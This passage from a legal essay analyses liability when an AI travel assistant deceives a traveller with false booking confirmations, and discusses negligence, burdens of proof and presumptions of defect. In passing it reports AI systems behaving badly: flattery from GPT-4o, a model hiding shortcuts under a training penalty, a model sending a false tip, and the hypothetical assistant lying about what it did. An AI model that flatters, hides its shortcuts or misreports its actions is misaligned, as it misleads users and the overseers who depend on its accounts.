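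### Who prefers which explanation

We might expect each party to favour the explanation that clears it. The travel company will blame the developer's training, and the developer will blame the travel company's prompt or an unforeseeable quirk of the model. The traveller's lawyer will look for evidence that the deception was deliberate, which would make punitive damages easier to win. But insurance policies often exclude deliberate wrongdoing, so a finding of negligence may be what gets the traveller paid.

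A developer has less to gain from saying that the model intended the deception than the idea of a responsibility gap suggests. It would be admitting to selling a product that schemes against customers, and AB 316 would bar the claim as a defence in California anyway. Saying that training produced the lie and nobody could have known would help the developer more. Critics who watch only for "the AI did it" may therefore miss the defence more likely to succeed.

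The public accounts from three developers fit this expectation. OpenAI traced flattery in GPT-4o mainly to changes in its reward signals, Google traced hidden shortcuts to a penalty it had applied by accident, and Anthropic concluded that its model had only been producing example content when it sent the false tip. None concluded that a person wanted the result or that the model was trying to deceive anyone. These explanations may well be correct, since the available evidence supports each better than a deliberate plan.

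The companies also published facts that hurt them. OpenAI disclosed that its testers had misgivings before the launch, and Google released the figures showing that concealment had more than tripled. These disclosures are evidence against the idea that developers simply choose whichever story suits them, but the companies chose to make them, and unpublished cases would be a better test. Carroll and colleagues note that outsiders usually need the owner's permission to study a system's effects on users, and that owners rarely give it when the conclusions might harm their reputation.

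### Who has to produce the evidence

To prove negligence, the traveller has to show what the developer should have done differently. Suppose that, given the evidence she can find, there is a 45 percent chance that ratings taught the assistant to lie, a 35 percent chance that it copied false confirmations from its pretraining text and a 20 percent chance that the travel company's prompt was responsible. Civil courts usually require a claim to be more likely than not to be true. She therefore loses whether she alleges that the developer mishandled the ratings or that it failed to correct what the model had learned in pretraining, even though there is an 80 percent chance that the fault arose during the developer's work.

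Hilbert recommends a rebuttable presumption of defect to deal with this. If a system causes a foreseeable type of harm, the court would presume it defective unless the developer showed that it took adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. The traveller would not need to identify which stage of training went wrong. The developer, which has the saved models and the original ratings, could run the comparisons that she cannot.

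Gervais and Nay suggest that courts should draw adverse inferences against defendants who control a system and cannot reconstruct what it did. They also want regulators to require logs and records of each version. The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive included a related rule, a rebuttable presumption that would have made causation easier to prove, but the Commission later withdrew the proposal.

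A presumption can be unfair if it falls on the wrong company. The travel company controls its system prompt and conversation logs, but it may know as little about the ratings as the traveller does. If a court made it disprove a defect in training, it would lose because it lacks the developer's records. It is fairer to ask each company to explain the parts of the system it controls, and to let the travel company recover its losses from a developer that refuses to disclose its records. The burden would also be heavier for a small developer, since retraining a model several times can be expensive. A court could accept cheaper evidence, such as tests on saved checkpoints, when retraining would cost far more than the claim is worth.

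Presuming a defect should not lead to presuming intent. The developer's failure to explain the false confirmations would be a fair reason to make it refund 400 euros, but weak evidence that anyone there wanted to deceive her. The *Model Penal Code* and American constitutional law both require prosecutors to prove the elements of a crime beyond reasonable doubt, so a criminal fraud charge would still need evidence of what people there intended, such as an internal email or an instruction to hide failures.
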